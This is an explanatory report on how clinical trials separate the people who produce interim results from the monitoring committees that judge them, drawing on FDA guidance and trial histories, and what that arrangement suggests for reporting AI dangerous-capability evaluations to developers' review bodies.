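# Separating those who produce AI evaluation results from those who judge them

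## What does it mean to separate producing evaluation results from judging them?

An AI evaluation is a test that helps a company decide whether to keep training a model, whether to release it, and what safeguards to add first. The people who run the test and write up the result usually work for the company that wants to release the model. Clinical research faced a similar problem in the 1960s. Someone has to look at the results of a drug trial while patients are still taking the drug, but the trial's sponsor and the doctors running it both have a stake in what those results show. It became common for a separate committee to judge the results. Later, in many trials run by drug companies, an outside statistician also began to prepare the results for the committee.

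### The clinical trial

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to the new treatment or to a comparison, often a placebo (a dummy pill) or standard care. If the groups' outcomes then differ by more than chance would explain, the treatment is the likely cause. Many trials also use blinding, which keeps patients, doctors or both from knowing who is getting which treatment, because that knowledge can change how patients report symptoms and how doctors assess them. The company or institution that initiates the trial and is responsible for it is called the sponsor.

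Unblinded data are trial results broken down by the treatment patients received. In its draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, treats results as unblinded even when the two groups are labeled only A and B. Anyone who sees A doing much better can make a fair guess at which group got the drug. FDA still listed the draft as not in effect in July 2026, so its 2006 guidance stands.

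An interim analysis is a look at the results before the trial has finished, mainly to protect patients. If the drug is killing people, or works so well that withholding it from the comparison group has become hard to justify, nobody should wait until the planned end date to find out. But repeated looks raise the risk of a false positive. In a trial designed to accept a 5% risk, two looks at the data raise it to about 8% and five looks to about 14%, according to DeMets, Furberg and Friedman in *Monitoring Committees*. In the early days, investigators routinely saw the interim data, and it was not uncommon for them to stop a trial as soon as the result became nominally significant, according to Ellenberg (2012) in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*. Trials now set in advance how strong the evidence must be to stop early.

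The data monitoring committee is the group of experts that reviews these accumulating results and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. Most of its members are clinicians, and at least one is a statistician. FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) acknowledges that the committee's independence is limited, because the sponsor generally picks the members, assigns their responsibilities and pays them, and the sponsor decides whether to follow their advice. But the committee is generally the only group overseeing the trial that sees the unblinded data.

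The reporting statistician analyses those unblinded data and presents them to the committee. This person is independent if they work outside both the sponsor and the trial's management. The committee has its own statistician, a voting member who reads the report and helps judge it.

### The AI evaluation

In an AI evaluation, somebody gives the model a set of tasks, a person or a program scores what the model does, and the result is a number or a written finding. The evaluations most relevant to this report test for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a weapon or breaking into computer systems. The log of a run is the full record of its prompts, model outputs, tool actions (the commands the model issued, the files it opened), settings, errors and scores. A log can hold far more text than a committee could read, so somebody writes an evaluation report from it.

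That report goes to the review body, which may be a committee, a single officer or a board, depending on the company. The review body often has to decide whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards.

Elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test, has no close counterpart in trials. A model may fail a task with one prompt and solve it with another, or fail on the first attempt and succeed on the fifth. A low score can therefore result from a weak model or from poor elicitation, and a reader can't tell which from the score alone.

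### One test, four roles

In a made-up example, a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into computers without expert help. It builds 100 practice systems, each with a security flaw. Under its policy, breaking into half of them is a sign that the model has reached the threshold.

Whoever runs the test chooses the prompt, the tools, the time limit and the number of attempts, and these choices alone could change the score a lot.

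Suppose an evaluation's log shows 40 successes, 40 plain failures, 12 runs in which the practice system crashed before the model could act, and 8 in which the model refused to try. Whoever controls the log decides who may open it, how long it is kept, and whether the logs of an earlier round, with a different prompt, are stored with it.

Whoever writes the report has to decide which attempts to count. Counting all 100 gives a success rate of 40%. The writer could leave out the 12 crashes, because a crashed system is no evidence about the model's ability, which gives 40 of 88, or 45%. The writer could also leave out the 8 refusals, because a refusal shows unwillingness rather than inability and a determined user might get round it. That gives 40 of 80, or 50%. The arithmetic is right in all three cases and a careful writer could defend any of them, but only 50% reaches the threshold.

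The review body then judges the result. It reads that the model scored 40%, below the threshold, and concludes that ordinary safeguards are enough. If it has only the report, it won't learn about the crashes and has no particular reason to ask about them.

One team can hold all four roles. A developer that sets up a review body separates the judging from the other roles, but a single team may still run the evaluation, analyse it and write the report. The judges can then disagree with the team's conclusion, but they depend on the team for everything they know about the test. A team that has spent months on a model and expects it to be safe may report 40% in good faith, because that seems the natural number to report.

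One argument for keeping the roles together is that the people who ran the test know which crashes were bugs and which were caused by the model, while an outsider has to learn this from them. Trials face the same trade-off. Ellenberg notes that a separate reporting statistician may know the study less well than the one who designed it, which can make communication with the committee harder.

### The two jobs of a firewall

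A firewall is a set of rules and access controls that stops people with a stake in a result from influencing it or, where needed, from seeing it early. In guidance for trials, the main argument for a firewall is the danger of people seeing results early, whereas the main worry about AI developers is that they could influence the results.

Seeing results early is dangerous because people who know how a study is going may change it in response. Ellenberg gives the example of a trial set up to measure improvement in heart failure. Partway through, another study reports that a related drug greatly improves survival but does little for heart failure, so the sponsor considers making survival the main outcome instead. The change may be reasonable, but if the trial's statistician takes part in the decision already knowing that the interim results strongly favour survival, nobody outside can tell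 whether the statistician would have quietly discouraged it had the results pointed the other way. This bias can arise without anyone misreporting a number. FDA's 2006 guidance calls it "unavoidable, but unmeasurable" and warns that even a facial expression could reveal the results.

The danger of shaping is that an interested person influences what the judges read. A sponsor's statistician who wanted a drug to pass its interim review could choose flattering tables or hide a worrying one. In its 2006 guidance, FDA lists protection from the sponsor's interests among the reasons for an independent committee, and concedes that an outside statistician paid by the sponsor may feel some of the same pressures as an employee. But its discussion of who should perform the interim analysis is almost entirely about leaks and about decisions on the trial's design. This is clearest in the exception it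 makes for sponsors' own employees. FDA generally discourages sponsors from giving them the interim analysis, but accepts it where secure procedures keep the results from everyone else at the company. Those procedures would prevent leaks but wouldn't stop the employee from slanting the report.

Funders have also put pressure on the judges of trial results. In the Women's Health Initiative, a large set of trials funded by the US government, representatives of the funding institute had access to the interim data and took full part in the monitoring sessions. Ellenberg reports that the institute would not let the monitoring committee discuss its recommendations privately, and at times pressed it on what to recommend. The institute later changed its policy to allow private sessions. A government funder has no drug to sell, so this kind of pressure evidently does not require a commercial motive.

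The balance between the two dangers is different at an AI developer. The company has good reasons to see results early, because it uses them to fix the model and to decide which safeguards to build, and there is usually no comparison group whose treatment a leak could spoil. The most important thing is that the review body gets a fair account of the test. Early knowledge can still do harm. In the made-up example, a team that watched the count of successes climb to 48 could decide on that basis that it had tried enough prompts. Hiding the running score would prevent this, but the same team would still write the report. How well clinical trials support the claim that firewalls work therefore depends on which of the two jobs the evidence concerns.

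### Trial committees read summaries too

Like an AI review body working from a digest, trial committees mostly read summaries rather than raw patient records. The FDA's 2024 draft guidance says that a committee should generally get summaries of serious adverse events for each treatment group, and recommends against routinely reviewing every adverse event individually. Committees do see some individual cases. The analysis plan for *PRECIOUS*, a trial of ways to prevent complications in elderly stroke patients, gives the monitoring board a listing of all serious adverse event reports alongside aggregate results for each group.

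The trial arrangement, when a sponsor follows it fully, differs in who writes the summary and what the committee can do if the summary is not enough. The sponsor may suggest tables for the report, but FDA's 2006 guidance recommends that the reporting statistician have enough access to the data and familiarity with the study to run further analyses when the committee asks. Under the 2024 draft, those requests can go beyond the analysis plan the sponsor filed with the regulator. Both documents also advise sponsors to archive the datasets behind each interim analysis, because FDA may ask for them.

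An AI review body with the same power could ask how many of the 100 runs had failed for technical reasons. Someone outside the producing team would then count them in the log, so the review body would not need to read it. A summary by an independent author, with the log available for checking, may serve the judges better than raw records they have no time to read. This partly answers the complaint that a review body "only sees a summary".

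### Where monitoring committees came from

One of the first trials with such a committee was the Coronary Drug Project, which began enrolling patients in 1965. It compared five drugs that alter blood fats with a placebo in 8,341 people who had already had a heart attack, at 53 clinical sites. The National Heart Institute, part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), was unsure how to oversee a trial of that size, so it commissioned a report, which a committee led by Bernard Greenberg delivered in 1967. As DeMets and colleagues recount, the Greenberg Report described a board of senior experts who contributed no data to the study as "almost essential" and recommended a mechanism to end a trial early. According to FDA's summary, the reasoning was that somebody had to watch the accumulating results to keep patients safe, and that people closely involved in a trial might not be fully objective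 about them. In its concern about biased judgement, the original argument is closer to the AI case than much of the later guidance.

Until 1968, the project's investigators saw the outcome data as they came in. In April of that year its Policy Board, a group of outside scientists, recommended ending this and having a Safety Monitoring Committee review the data instead. The new committee was hardly independent by present standards. Its first members included staff of the institute and of the data coordinating centre, the chairman of the trial's steering committee, and one statistician from outside the study. More outsiders joined later. Essentially all the cooperative trials the institute funded afterwards had a separate committee to review outcome data, and the idea spread to other NIH institutes and to industry.

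In the early version of this system, the statisticians who prepared the committee's reports belonged to the coordinating centre that collected the data. Drug companies used monitoring committees only occasionally before the 1990s. As the committees became more common, many industry trials moved the statistical unit out of the organisation that collected and managed the data. *The independent statistician model* (2018) dates this change to the early 1990s. Fisher, Roecker and DeMets, who worked at a separate statistical centre of this kind at the University of Wisconsin, called the new arrangement the industry-modified NIH model in *The Role of an Independent Statistical Analysis Center* (2001).

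*The Independent Statistician*, a set of lecture slides, diagrams the arrangement, using the PROMISE trial of 1991 as its example. Clinical centres treat the patients, the sponsor or a contractor runs the centre that holds the data, and a separate statistical centre with an independent statistician prepares the analysis for the monitoring committee. In the late 1960s, judging began to move away from the people running trials. Writing the report followed more than twenty years later, but in this model the sponsor could still keep the records.

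## How do trial results reach the monitoring committee without passing through the sponsor?

Most of the data in a drug company's trial do pass through the sponsor. Its staff, or a contractor working for it, collect the patients' records, correct errors in them and keep the database. But the sponsor doesn't have the treatment code, the list of which patient received which treatment. Someone with the database but not the code can see that 60 of 2,000 patients have died, but can't tell whether the drug is preventing deaths or causing them. The reporting statistician combines the database with the code, and the results go only to the data monitoring committee.

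An AI evaluation has nothing quite like the treatment code. Anyone who can open the log can count the successes, so a developer couldn't directly copy the part of the arrangement that relies on the code. Other parts, such as fixing the analysis in advance and keeping the data behind each report, don't depend on it.

### The statistical data analysis centre

The reporting statistician often works in a team called the statistical data analysis centre. According to the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative's recommendations, *Data Monitoring Committees* (2025), this team may be part of the organisation that collects the data or separate from it.

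In the older NIH model, a coordinating centre, often in a university statistics department, handled the trial's data and did the interim analyses. Fisher and colleagues explain that drug companies generally didn't want to hand their data to such a centre. Companies have to submit the data to regulators in a form that fits the rest of the drug's file, which is easier if their own staff or a contractor working to their specifications collect it. The industry-modified model therefore leaves data collection with the sponsor or its contractor, whose data management centre works without knowing which treatment each patient received, and moves only the interim analyses to an outside statistical centre. The first trial Fisher and colleagues know of that worked this way was MIAMI, which tested the drug metoprolol in people having a heart attack.

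Besides independence, another motive was to help the doctors who ran the trial publish. Companies tend to move their staff to other projects when a drug fails, and the doctors then struggle to get further analyses done. A university statistical centre with its own copy of the data could help them. The paper is based on seven industry trials that its authors' own centre had served, so it is a good guide to how the route works but can't show that it leads to better decisions than other routes.

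The paper by Fisher and colleagues appeared in volume 35 of the *Drug Information Journal*. The publisher now lists it under the journal's later title, *Therapeutic Innovation & Regulatory Science*. *The SDAC Reporting Model*, a web page about the Wisconsin method, wrongly lists it under *Statistics in Medicine*.

### Before there are any results

The committee works under a charter, a written set of rules that it and the sponsor agree on, ideally before the first patient enrols. Either may draft it, but Fisher and colleagues suggest that the statistical centre do so. Under the FDA's 2024 draft, the charter should name who will create each report, who may open it and where it will be stored. Agreeing on the rules early prevents anyone from adjusting them later to suit the results. The FDA may ask to see the charter before the trial begins.

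A separate interim analysis plan lists the tables and graphs that the committee will receive. At Wisconsin, the statistical centre wrote the plan, and the sponsor's statistician and the committee reviewed it. For each table, the plan normally gave the source of the data and the denominator (which patients are counted). The writer in the made-up AI evaluation could choose the denominator after seeing the results, but a trial's plan fixes it before anyone knows what result each choice would give. The plan is only a partial safeguard, because Fisher and colleagues expect the content of reports to change as the data accumulate and the committee asks for other things.

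The committee uses the plan's limits for stopping a trial early as a guide, but does not have to follow them. FDA's 2006 guidance gives the example of a drug whose benefit has passed the limit but which has raised a new safety concern. FDA expects sponsors to let the committee use its judgement.

*Roles of Statisticians in Data Safety Monitoring Boards (DSMBs) and Interim Analysis*, an industry blog post by Pokhariyal, describes a procedure in which the trial statistician then writes the programs that turn the data into tables. This statistician designs the trial's analysis and advises the people running it. The trial statistician must not learn the interim results, but properly testing tables that compare two groups requires data divided into two groups. A dummy treatment code solves this problem by randomly assigning each patient to an invented group. The programs can then produce a full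 set of correctly laid-out tables with meaningless comparisons.

The trial statistician sends the programs and the data, still without real codes, to the reporting statistician by encrypted transfer. Pokhariyal calls for checking every table under the dummy code and comparing the trial statistician's output with the tables that the reporting statistician later produces with the real one. These checks should catch errors, such as a program that drops 50 patients, before the committee has to rely on the results.

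This arrangement leaves the sponsor's side with some influence over the report. Whoever writes the programs decides what the committee sees first, but without knowing which tables will make the drug look good. They could still leave out a kind of table that tends to make drugs of that type look bad. The Wisconsin centre used its own reporting system, which gave the sponsor's statistician less control over the tables.

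### From the data cut to the two reports

On a date set for the review, the data management centre takes a snapshot of the database, called the data cut, and sends it to the statistical centre without treatment codes. CTTI also recommends transfers between meetings, on a schedule written into the charter, so that the statistical centre has recent data if something goes wrong. The committee may also look at data that hasn't been fully checked, because patients could be harmed while it waits for more reliable numbers.

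A sponsor that controls the database could in principle remove some deaths from it. Without the code showing which patients received which treatment, it would struggle to do this in a way that favoured the drug, because it wouldn't know which deaths to remove. Withholding the code doesn't prevent honest mistakes, and it offers less protection in trials where doctors and patients know the treatment, since the sponsor's medical staff may then know it too when they review each case.

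Fisher and colleagues therefore recommend that the statistical centre get a few key facts from another source. In one of their trials, an automated telephone system assigned patients to treatments, and the contractor that ran it sent the enrolment records straight to the centre. In several others, the doctors faxed the enrolment form and the main outcome forms to the statistical centre as well as to the data management centre or the sponsor. The statisticians could compare these records with the database and report any mismatch. This comparison does more than any other step in the route to catch missing or altered records, but it covers only the facts that the centre receives from both sources.

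The statistical centre also needs the real treatment code. Fisher and colleagues advise sending it once, before the trial starts. In a trial of a haemoglobin solution for severely injured patients, having the code early let the centre notice more deaths among patients receiving the solution before the first planned interim analysis, when it had very little data. The centre told the committee, which asked for more data. Within 72 hours, the sponsor had requested the data from every site, and its contractor had entered them and sent them on. Enrolment stopped 24 days later. The committee still depended on the sponsor to collect the data, and a sponsor that receives such an urgent request can probably guess that something is wrong.

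For a planned review, the reporting statistician replaces the dummy code with the real one and runs the programs again to produce two reports. The open report pools the treatment groups and mostly covers the conduct of the trial, such as recruitment, dropouts and late or missing data. The closed report gives the outcomes and side effects for each group. At Wisconsin, the same software produced both reports and omitted any analysis from the open report that would reveal a difference between treatments.

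The closed report needs to include benefits as well as harms. Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets (2018), in *Data Monitoring Committees*, report that some sponsors have tried to restrict committees to safety data. In a trial of a drug that prevents blood clots, a committee restricted in this way might see extra bleeding without learning that the drug was also preventing heart attacks. Fisher and colleagues write that the statistical centre should give the committee "impartial data analyses, not conclusions". Members receive the report about a week before they meet.

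### What 60 deaths look like in each report

Suppose a trial gives 1,000 patients a drug and 1,000 a placebo, and 60 of the 2,000 have died by the data cut. If the open report includes deaths, it gives the combined figure of 60, or 3%. The closed report shows 40 deaths in one group (4%) and 20 in the other (2%).

From the 3% figure, the sponsor and the trial statistician can work out whether enough deaths are occurring for the trial to answer its question. They can't tell how the drug affects deaths, because the figure would be the same if the deaths were split evenly, 30 and 30, or if either group had 40 and the other 20.

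People who see only pooled results might still guess whether the drug works. If they had expected 4% of the placebo group to die by now, a pooled rate of 3% could mean that the drug had cut deaths to 2%. It could also mean that the drug did nothing and the trial had enrolled healthier people than planned. Fleming and colleagues give the example of a cancer trial in which past evidence suggests that about 15% of patients on the comparison treatment will survive two years. A pooled survival of 25% would strongly suggest that the new drug works, and 10% that it doesn't. Either impression could be wrong, but people might act on it. Fleming and colleagues would therefore give pooled outcomes only to those who need them, for example to check whether the trial is large enough. The Wisconsin open report, which summarised the data without regard to treatment, was available to anyone the sponsor chose.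 On the stricter view, a report shared that widely shouldn't include the 3%.

The committee's members also know which group took the drug, while the sponsor would see an overall death rate of 3% either way. If the drug had no effect, chance alone would split 60 deaths at least as unevenly as 40 to 20 about 1.3% of the time. Suppose the plan allows the trial to stop early for benefit only if this figure is below 0.5%. If the 2% group took the drug, the result is promising but doesn't meet that standard, so the committee will probably let the trial continue. If the 4% group took the drug, the committee may well recommend stopping, because under FDA's 2006 guidance it is usually appropriate to demand less proof of harm than of benefit.

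### The meeting

The review usually begins with an open session, where the sponsor's representatives, the doctors running the trial and sometimes FDA staff discuss the open report with the committee. The sponsor can, for example, explain why one hospital's forms are late or share news from another trial of the same drug. The committee can use what these people know about the trial without showing them the results.

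They then leave, and the committee discusses the closed report with only the reporting statistician present. If a sponsor insists on having its own people in the closed session, FDA recommends that committee members be able to continue without them in an executive session. According to Fisher and colleagues, the statistical centre generally leads the discussion of the report and explains its assumptions and any problems with the data. Afterwards the centre's staff should collect the printed copies and check the room for anything left behind.

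The report may not answer all of the committee's questions. In the invented trial, members might want to know whether the 40 deaths came mostly from one hospital, or whether they occurred soon after the first dose. CTTI says that a committee may request unplanned analyses, and even extra meetings, without notifying the sponsor. The secrecy matters because a sponsor that heard the committee had asked for deaths in the first week could guess what it was worried about.

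FDA's 2024 draft mentions analyses of whether a trial still has a reasonable chance of success, and of how much that answer depends on the assumptions behind it. The reporting statistician can run these on the data already at the centre. If a question can only be answered from hospital records that nobody has collected, the request for them has to go through the people running the trial, as it did with the haemoglobin solution.

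### The recommendation and the records

Most reviews by a data monitoring committee (DMC) end with a recommendation to continue the trial. For these, FDA accepts a report to the sponsor as short as "The DMC recommends that the study continue as designed." If the committee wants a change, it should send the sponsor only the data needed for a reasoned decision. A recommendation to stop the invented trial for harm would probably have to include the 40 and 20 deaths. A recommendation to add a blood test might need only a sentence about the risk the test is meant to detect.

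Fisher and colleagues suggest that the committee send its recommendation within a week, without hinting at any difference between treatments, and that the sponsor reply in writing. CTTI advises sending it to a steering committee or to company leaders with the authority to act, rather than to the staff running the trial. The sponsor can still reject the advice after trying to reach agreement, but CTTI says the sponsor should then give regulators and the ethics boards overseeing the trial its reasons and the committee's written recommendation.

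The FDA normally doesn't see interim results, because its staff may have to approve a change to the trial and would face the same problem as the sponsor if they knew which change would help the drug. When the committee makes a recommendation because of serious side effects, the sponsor may be legally required to report the finding. The FDA asks to be told about safety recommendations even when the law doesn't require it.

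Some trials deliberately release interim results to support an early decision on marketing the drug. Fleming and colleagues describe how this went wrong in LIGHT, a trial of a weight-loss drug's heart safety in about 9,000 people. The trial was to run until 378 patients had died of heart disease or had a heart attack or stroke. After the first 94 such events, 35 in the drug group and 59 in the placebo group, the committee recommended releasing the figures to regulators and a restricted team at the sponsor. The FDA approved the drug, but learned that more than 100 people had seen the results, including the sponsor's board.

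At the next review the newer events pointed the other way, with 55 in the drug group and 43 in the placebo group. The committee recommended that the trial continue in confidence. That same day the sponsor published the early figures in a filing about a patent that claimed a benefit for the heart. The steering committee then recommended ending the trial, which finished with 119 events against 124 and couldn't reliably answer its safety question. The monitoring committee had reported the early results accurately, but the sponsor damaged the trial by publishing them while it was still running.

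The minutes of each meeting have two parts. The part on the open session can go to the sponsor, while the part on the closed session, which includes the reasons for the recommendation, stays with the committee or the statistical centre until the trial ends. In the Wisconsin version, the notes can record majority and minority opinions without naming who held them. After the trial, FDA may request the closed minutes and the archived datasets. Someone else could then use the archived data, code and programs to rebuild the closed report and check what the committee was told, which confidentiality makes hard to do during the trial.

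The table shows who normally sees what in a blinded trial with an outside reporting statistician.

| Step | Sponsor | Trial statistician | Reporting statistician | Committee | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter and analysis plan | Drafts or reviews | Drafts or reviews | Drafts or reviews | Reviews and agrees | May ask to see them |
| Programs with dummy codes | Test tables | Writes and tests, in one version | Checks, or writes its own | Report template | Nothing |
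| Data cut | Data without codes | Data without codes | Data without codes | Nothing yet | Nothing |
| Real treatment codes | No | No | Yes | Yes, for reading the report | No |
| Open report | Yes | Yes | Prepares it | Yes | If the sponsor shares it |
| Closed report | No | No | Prepares it | Yes | Not normally during the trial |
| Open session | Attends | Attends | Attends | Attends | May attend |
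| Closed session | No | No | Presents | Attends | No |
| Further analyses | No, and may not know of them | No | Runs them | Yes | No |
| Recommendation | Yes, with minimal data | Any resulting change | Yes | Writes it | Major changes and safety matters, through the sponsor |
| Closed minutes and archived data | After the trial | After the trial | May keep them | Yes | On request after the trial |

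### When committees read individual cases

A committee reads about individual patients when a single case can suggest that the drug caused harm. FDA's 2006 guidance lists acute liver failure in a drug trial as an event worth examining in detail, because the drug is a likely cause. But people with diabetes already have more heart attacks, so if a patient in a diabetes drug trial has one, nobody can tell from that patient's file whether the drug was responsible. An effect would appear only as a higher rate of heart attacks in one group than in the other.

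For this reason FDA finds plain lists of adverse events "rarely useful" to a committee, especially lists that omit each patient's treatment. A member could read a list of the 60 deaths in the invented trial, with each patient's age, hospital and date of death, and still miss the split of 40 to 20, which the closed report shows in one row. The sponsor may ask the committee to look at a particular case that worries the sponsor's medical staff, and in some trials the committee reads the details of every death.

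The monitoring committee shouldn't classify cases, for example by deciding whether a death was cardiac. Its members know which treatment each patient received, and that could bias them unintentionally, so FDA's 2024 draft guidance gives this job to a separate group of experts who don't know.

AI evaluation logs contain both kinds of case. The log of one run may be enough to show that the practice system crashed before the model could act, much as one case of liver failure can point to a drug. But to tell whether a new prompt made the model more capable, it is better to compare success rates across many runs than to read runs one at a time.

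### Reports that label the arms only A and B

Some have argued that even the committee shouldn't know which group took the drug. Its report would compare group A with group B without identifying what each received. According to the FDA, supporters of these masked reports hope to make members more objective and to limit the damage if a copy reaches the wrong person.

FDA recommends against hiding from the committee which group is which, partly because the decision often depends on knowing. In the invented trial, a committee told that 4% of group A and 2% of group B had died wouldn't know whether this was a possible reason to stop or a promising result that needed more time. Also, if the drug is known to cause a rash, a table of rashes identifies the drug group. To prevent that, the statistician would have to label the groups differently in the tables of side effects and benefits, and then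 members couldn't weigh one against the other.

Fleming and colleagues call masking the committee misguided and point to the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which labelled its treatment groups A and B. By the time the statistical centre told the committee which group was which, 33 patients on the active treatment and 9 on placebo had died suddenly. Total deaths were 56 and 22. The committee promptly recommended stopping the trial. Fleming and colleagues say masking potentially delayed that recommendation, though nobody can know when a fully informed committee would have acted.

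They also mention two trials in which the treatment codes in the committee's report were reversed, so the drug's results appeared under the comparison treatment. The committees noticed because the side effects and other results didn't fit what they knew about the treatments. A masked report would have made that mistake much harder to find.

The dispute looks fairly one-sided in these documents, although only opponents of masking describe the case for it. FDA describes a common compromise that addresses the worry about lost copies, in which the printed report labels the treatment groups A and B and committee members receive the key separately.

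## Does it matter in trials who prepares the committee's report?

Who prepares the report matters most when someone wants to change a trial that is already running. A statistician who has seen the interim results can't give neutral advice on the change, and the US regulator has refused at least one proposal for that reason. It is much less clear that an outside statistician gives the committee a more honest or useful report. People on both sides argue from experience and individual cases, and no study seems to have compared trials with independent reporting statisticians to trials where the sponsor's employees prepared the report.

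Many of the arguments came up at a public meeting that FDA (2001) held in November 2001, a week after it published its draft guidance. The draft warned sponsors about having the same statisticians help run a trial and report its interim results to the committee, but it didn't forbid the practice. Several of the speakers continued the dispute in the journal *Statistics in Medicine* in 2004.

### Changing a trial after seeing its results

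Jay Siegel, who headed one of FDA's review offices, told the meeting about an NIH institute's trial of t-PA in people with strokes. The drug, which dissolves clots, was already on sale for heart attacks. The trial's main outcome was neurological function after 24 hours. A secondary outcome was disability after 90 days, which FDA considered a better basis for approving a drug.

After an interim analysis of about three quarters of the data, the steering committee proposed making disability the main outcome and enrolling more patients. The committee reasoned, sensibly, that if the trial succeeded, doctors might start prescribing the drug and refuse to enrol patients in a second trial, so this one needed to be definitive. Most of the committee hadn't seen the interim results, but the trial's statistician had seen them, took part in the discussions and then helped present the proposal to the FDA.

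FDA refused because the statistician knew whether the switch would help or hurt the chances of showing that the drug worked, and nobody could measure how far that knowledge had affected the proposal. The agency told the institute to finish the trial as planned and start another with the new main outcome. Both trials gave strongly positive results. The interim data had looked better for disability than for neurological function, so the switch would have helped the drug, whether or not the statistician had influenced the proposal.

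Nothing in Siegel's account suggests that the monitoring committee received a bad report. The harm was that the sponsor could no longer make a reasonable change and had to run a second trial instead. The second trial did have a benefit. Clot-dissolving drugs can cause bleeding in the brain, and Siegel thought it was probably good to have two successful trials.

A company ran into the same problem when it decided to enlarge one of its trials. It said it had always known the trial was too small, and that management had now found the money for a larger one. The company's own statistician had prepared the interim results for the monitoring committee, sat on the planning team and attended the meetings about the extension. The company obtained sworn affidavits that nobody had passed on the results. Siegel remarked that the affidavits didn't mention whether the statistician had smiled or nodded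 when colleagues proposed the change. FDA allowed the extension but warned the company that it had reservations about how it would interpret the data.

A small calculation shows why FDA was worried. If a drug does nothing, a trial built to the usual standard has a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit. Suppose the sponsor looks at the final result and doubles the size of the trial whenever the drug is ahead by at least one standard error (a measure of how far chance alone tends to move a result) but hasn't reached significance. The chance then rises to about 3.7%. It would stay at 2.5% if the sponsor enlarged the trial without knowing anything about the results, but an outsider couldn't tell which of the two had happened.

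### Separate roles, same employer

These cases are good evidence that the person who sees interim results should stay out of decisions about the trial's design. They don't show that this person has to work for somebody else.

Thomas Fleming, a biostatistician at the University of Washington, argued at the meeting for dividing the work between two statisticians. One would advise the people running the trial without knowing the interim results, while the other would connect the database with the monitoring committee and see all the data. If more money became available, or another study suggested a different outcome, the first statistician could join the discussion without raising suspicion.

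Steven Snapinn of the drug company Merck agreed with much of this. He had prepared unblinded reports for monitoring committees, and he said that a statistician who does so should take no part in discussions about changing the trial and should stay as isolated from the project as possible. But he thought a company employee could fill this role and would, in a sense, be working independently for the committee on that one study.

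One of Snapinn's examples shows why he worried about people seeing results early. During a placebo-controlled trial in type 2 diabetes, other trials reported very positive results for similar drugs, so it might no longer have been ethical to keep giving patients a placebo. The steering committee, which hadn't seen any of the trial's results, decided to stop. Snapinn was glad that the recommendation hadn't come from the monitoring committee, which could see them. To claim a benefit at that point under the rules for stopping early, the trial would have needed a p value (the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug did nothing) of about 0.001, compared with about 0.045 at its planned end. If the monitoring committee had seen a p value of 0.02, it might have found the ethical case for stopping more persuasive, and the sponsor could then have asked for the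 easier standard. This concern applies no matter who prepares the report, because the monitoring committee sees the results either way.

Snapinn, Cook and colleagues (2004), in *The role of the unblinded sponsor statistician*, set out Merck's case for using its own employees. An employee knows the treatment, the disease area and the aims of the study, and the company can hold the analysis to its own standards. They also list confidentiality as an advantage, including that of the treatment codes and the database. People usually assume the opposite, but the claim has some basis, since every transfer to a contractor creates another copy that somebody could lose. They conclude that these advantages outweigh any disadvantages, though this is a company judging its own practice.

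At the 2001 meeting, before Snapinn spoke, Siegel warned that separation inside a company can be difficult to achieve and to demonstrate. FDA had found unblinded statisticians who still met with the team developing the drug or reviewed amendments to the trial. An employee who followed Snapinn's rules would avoid this, but the agency would have to take the company's word for it. This is a good argument for an outside statistician even if every employee behaves well, since it is easier to check that an outsider stayed out of the company's meetings.

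In the later exchange, Siegel, O'Neill and colleagues (2004), in *Independence of the statistician who analyses unblinded data*, warn that giving one statistician both jobs might limit the sponsor's freedom to modify a running trial. This argument appeals to the sponsor's own interest and doesn't assume that company statisticians are dishonest. Pocock (2004), in *A major trial needs three statisticians*, goes further and recommends that the trial statistician, the reporting statistician and the committee's own statistician be separate people who communicate well with each other.

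### The statistician who knows the trial best

The objection to this separation is that it may make patients less safe. Joe Constantino, associate director of a data coordinating centre at the University of Pittsburgh, told the meeting that the statistician who works with the data every day is the one who monitors the trial for safety and brings problems to the committee. The committee may meet only two to four times a year. Someone who sees the data only before those meetings might miss a problem that a statistician working on the trial full time would have noticed within weeks.

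Larry Friedman of the NIH made a similar point. An independent statistician may not understand the protocol (the trial's detailed plan) as well as someone who works with it every day, and may not have received all the daily reports. He called independence a tool for good monitoring and warned against treating it as the goal. An insider might know that some hospitals had trouble collecting a certain measurement and warn the committee not to rely on it, while an outsider might present the same numbers without comment.

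Bryant (2004), in *What is the appropriate role of the trial statistician*, applied the objection to the cancer cooperative groups, research networks that run trials for the US National Cancer Institute. He read the FDA's draft as implying that the groups' own study statisticians should no longer see interim data from any of their trials. He argued that this would have minimal benefits in such groups, far smaller than those of keeping the study statistician in the monitoring process.

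The benefits might be smaller in publicly funded research because the sponsor has less to gain from a positive result. Rick Ferris of the National Eye Institute said he would have been equally happy with many of his trials if they had shown that the treatment didn't work. But the t-PA trial was publicly funded too, and FDA refused that change because of what the statistician knew. It would have had the same objection if the statistician had no preference about the result. So Bryant's argument is stronger against the fear of a slanted report than against the fear of biased changes to the design.

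The claim that only an insider can watch over safety day to day also seems too strong. In the haemoglobin trial that the Wisconsin centre monitored, an outside team with both the data and the treatment codes noticed extra deaths before the first planned analysis. One success doesn't prove that outside centres are generally as alert as insiders, but it shows that an outside reporting statistician can watch the data between meetings if the sponsor sends them often enough. Outsiders' lack of background knowledge is harder to fix, although time to learn the trial and the open session of each committee meeting both help.

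Ellenberg describes a compromise in which the trial statistician continues to analyse the interim data and report to the committee, but a different statistician, who hasn't seen the results, handles any decision about changing the design. The committee keeps the person who knows most about the trial, and the sponsor needs a second statistician only if a major change comes up, which is fairly unusual. The weak point is the timing, because the trial statistician has to withdraw before anyone starts discussing a change, and the idea for one may come out of an ordinary conversation with that statistician.

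### How independent is a contractor?

LeRoy Walters, an ethicist at Georgetown University, took the strictest position at the 2001 meeting. He said that everything the draft said about the committee's independence should apply equally to the statisticians who analyse the results by treatment group. His rule of thumb was that any trial with a monitoring committee should have an independent statistician or statistical centre. His argument follows from the case for an independent committee, because independent judges don't help much if the sponsor controls what they read. Ferris, who opposed a strict rule, conceded that "a lot of mischief can happen between the data and the data monitoring committee". He preferred to rely on competent people, and thought companies would suffer in the end if they fudged the data.

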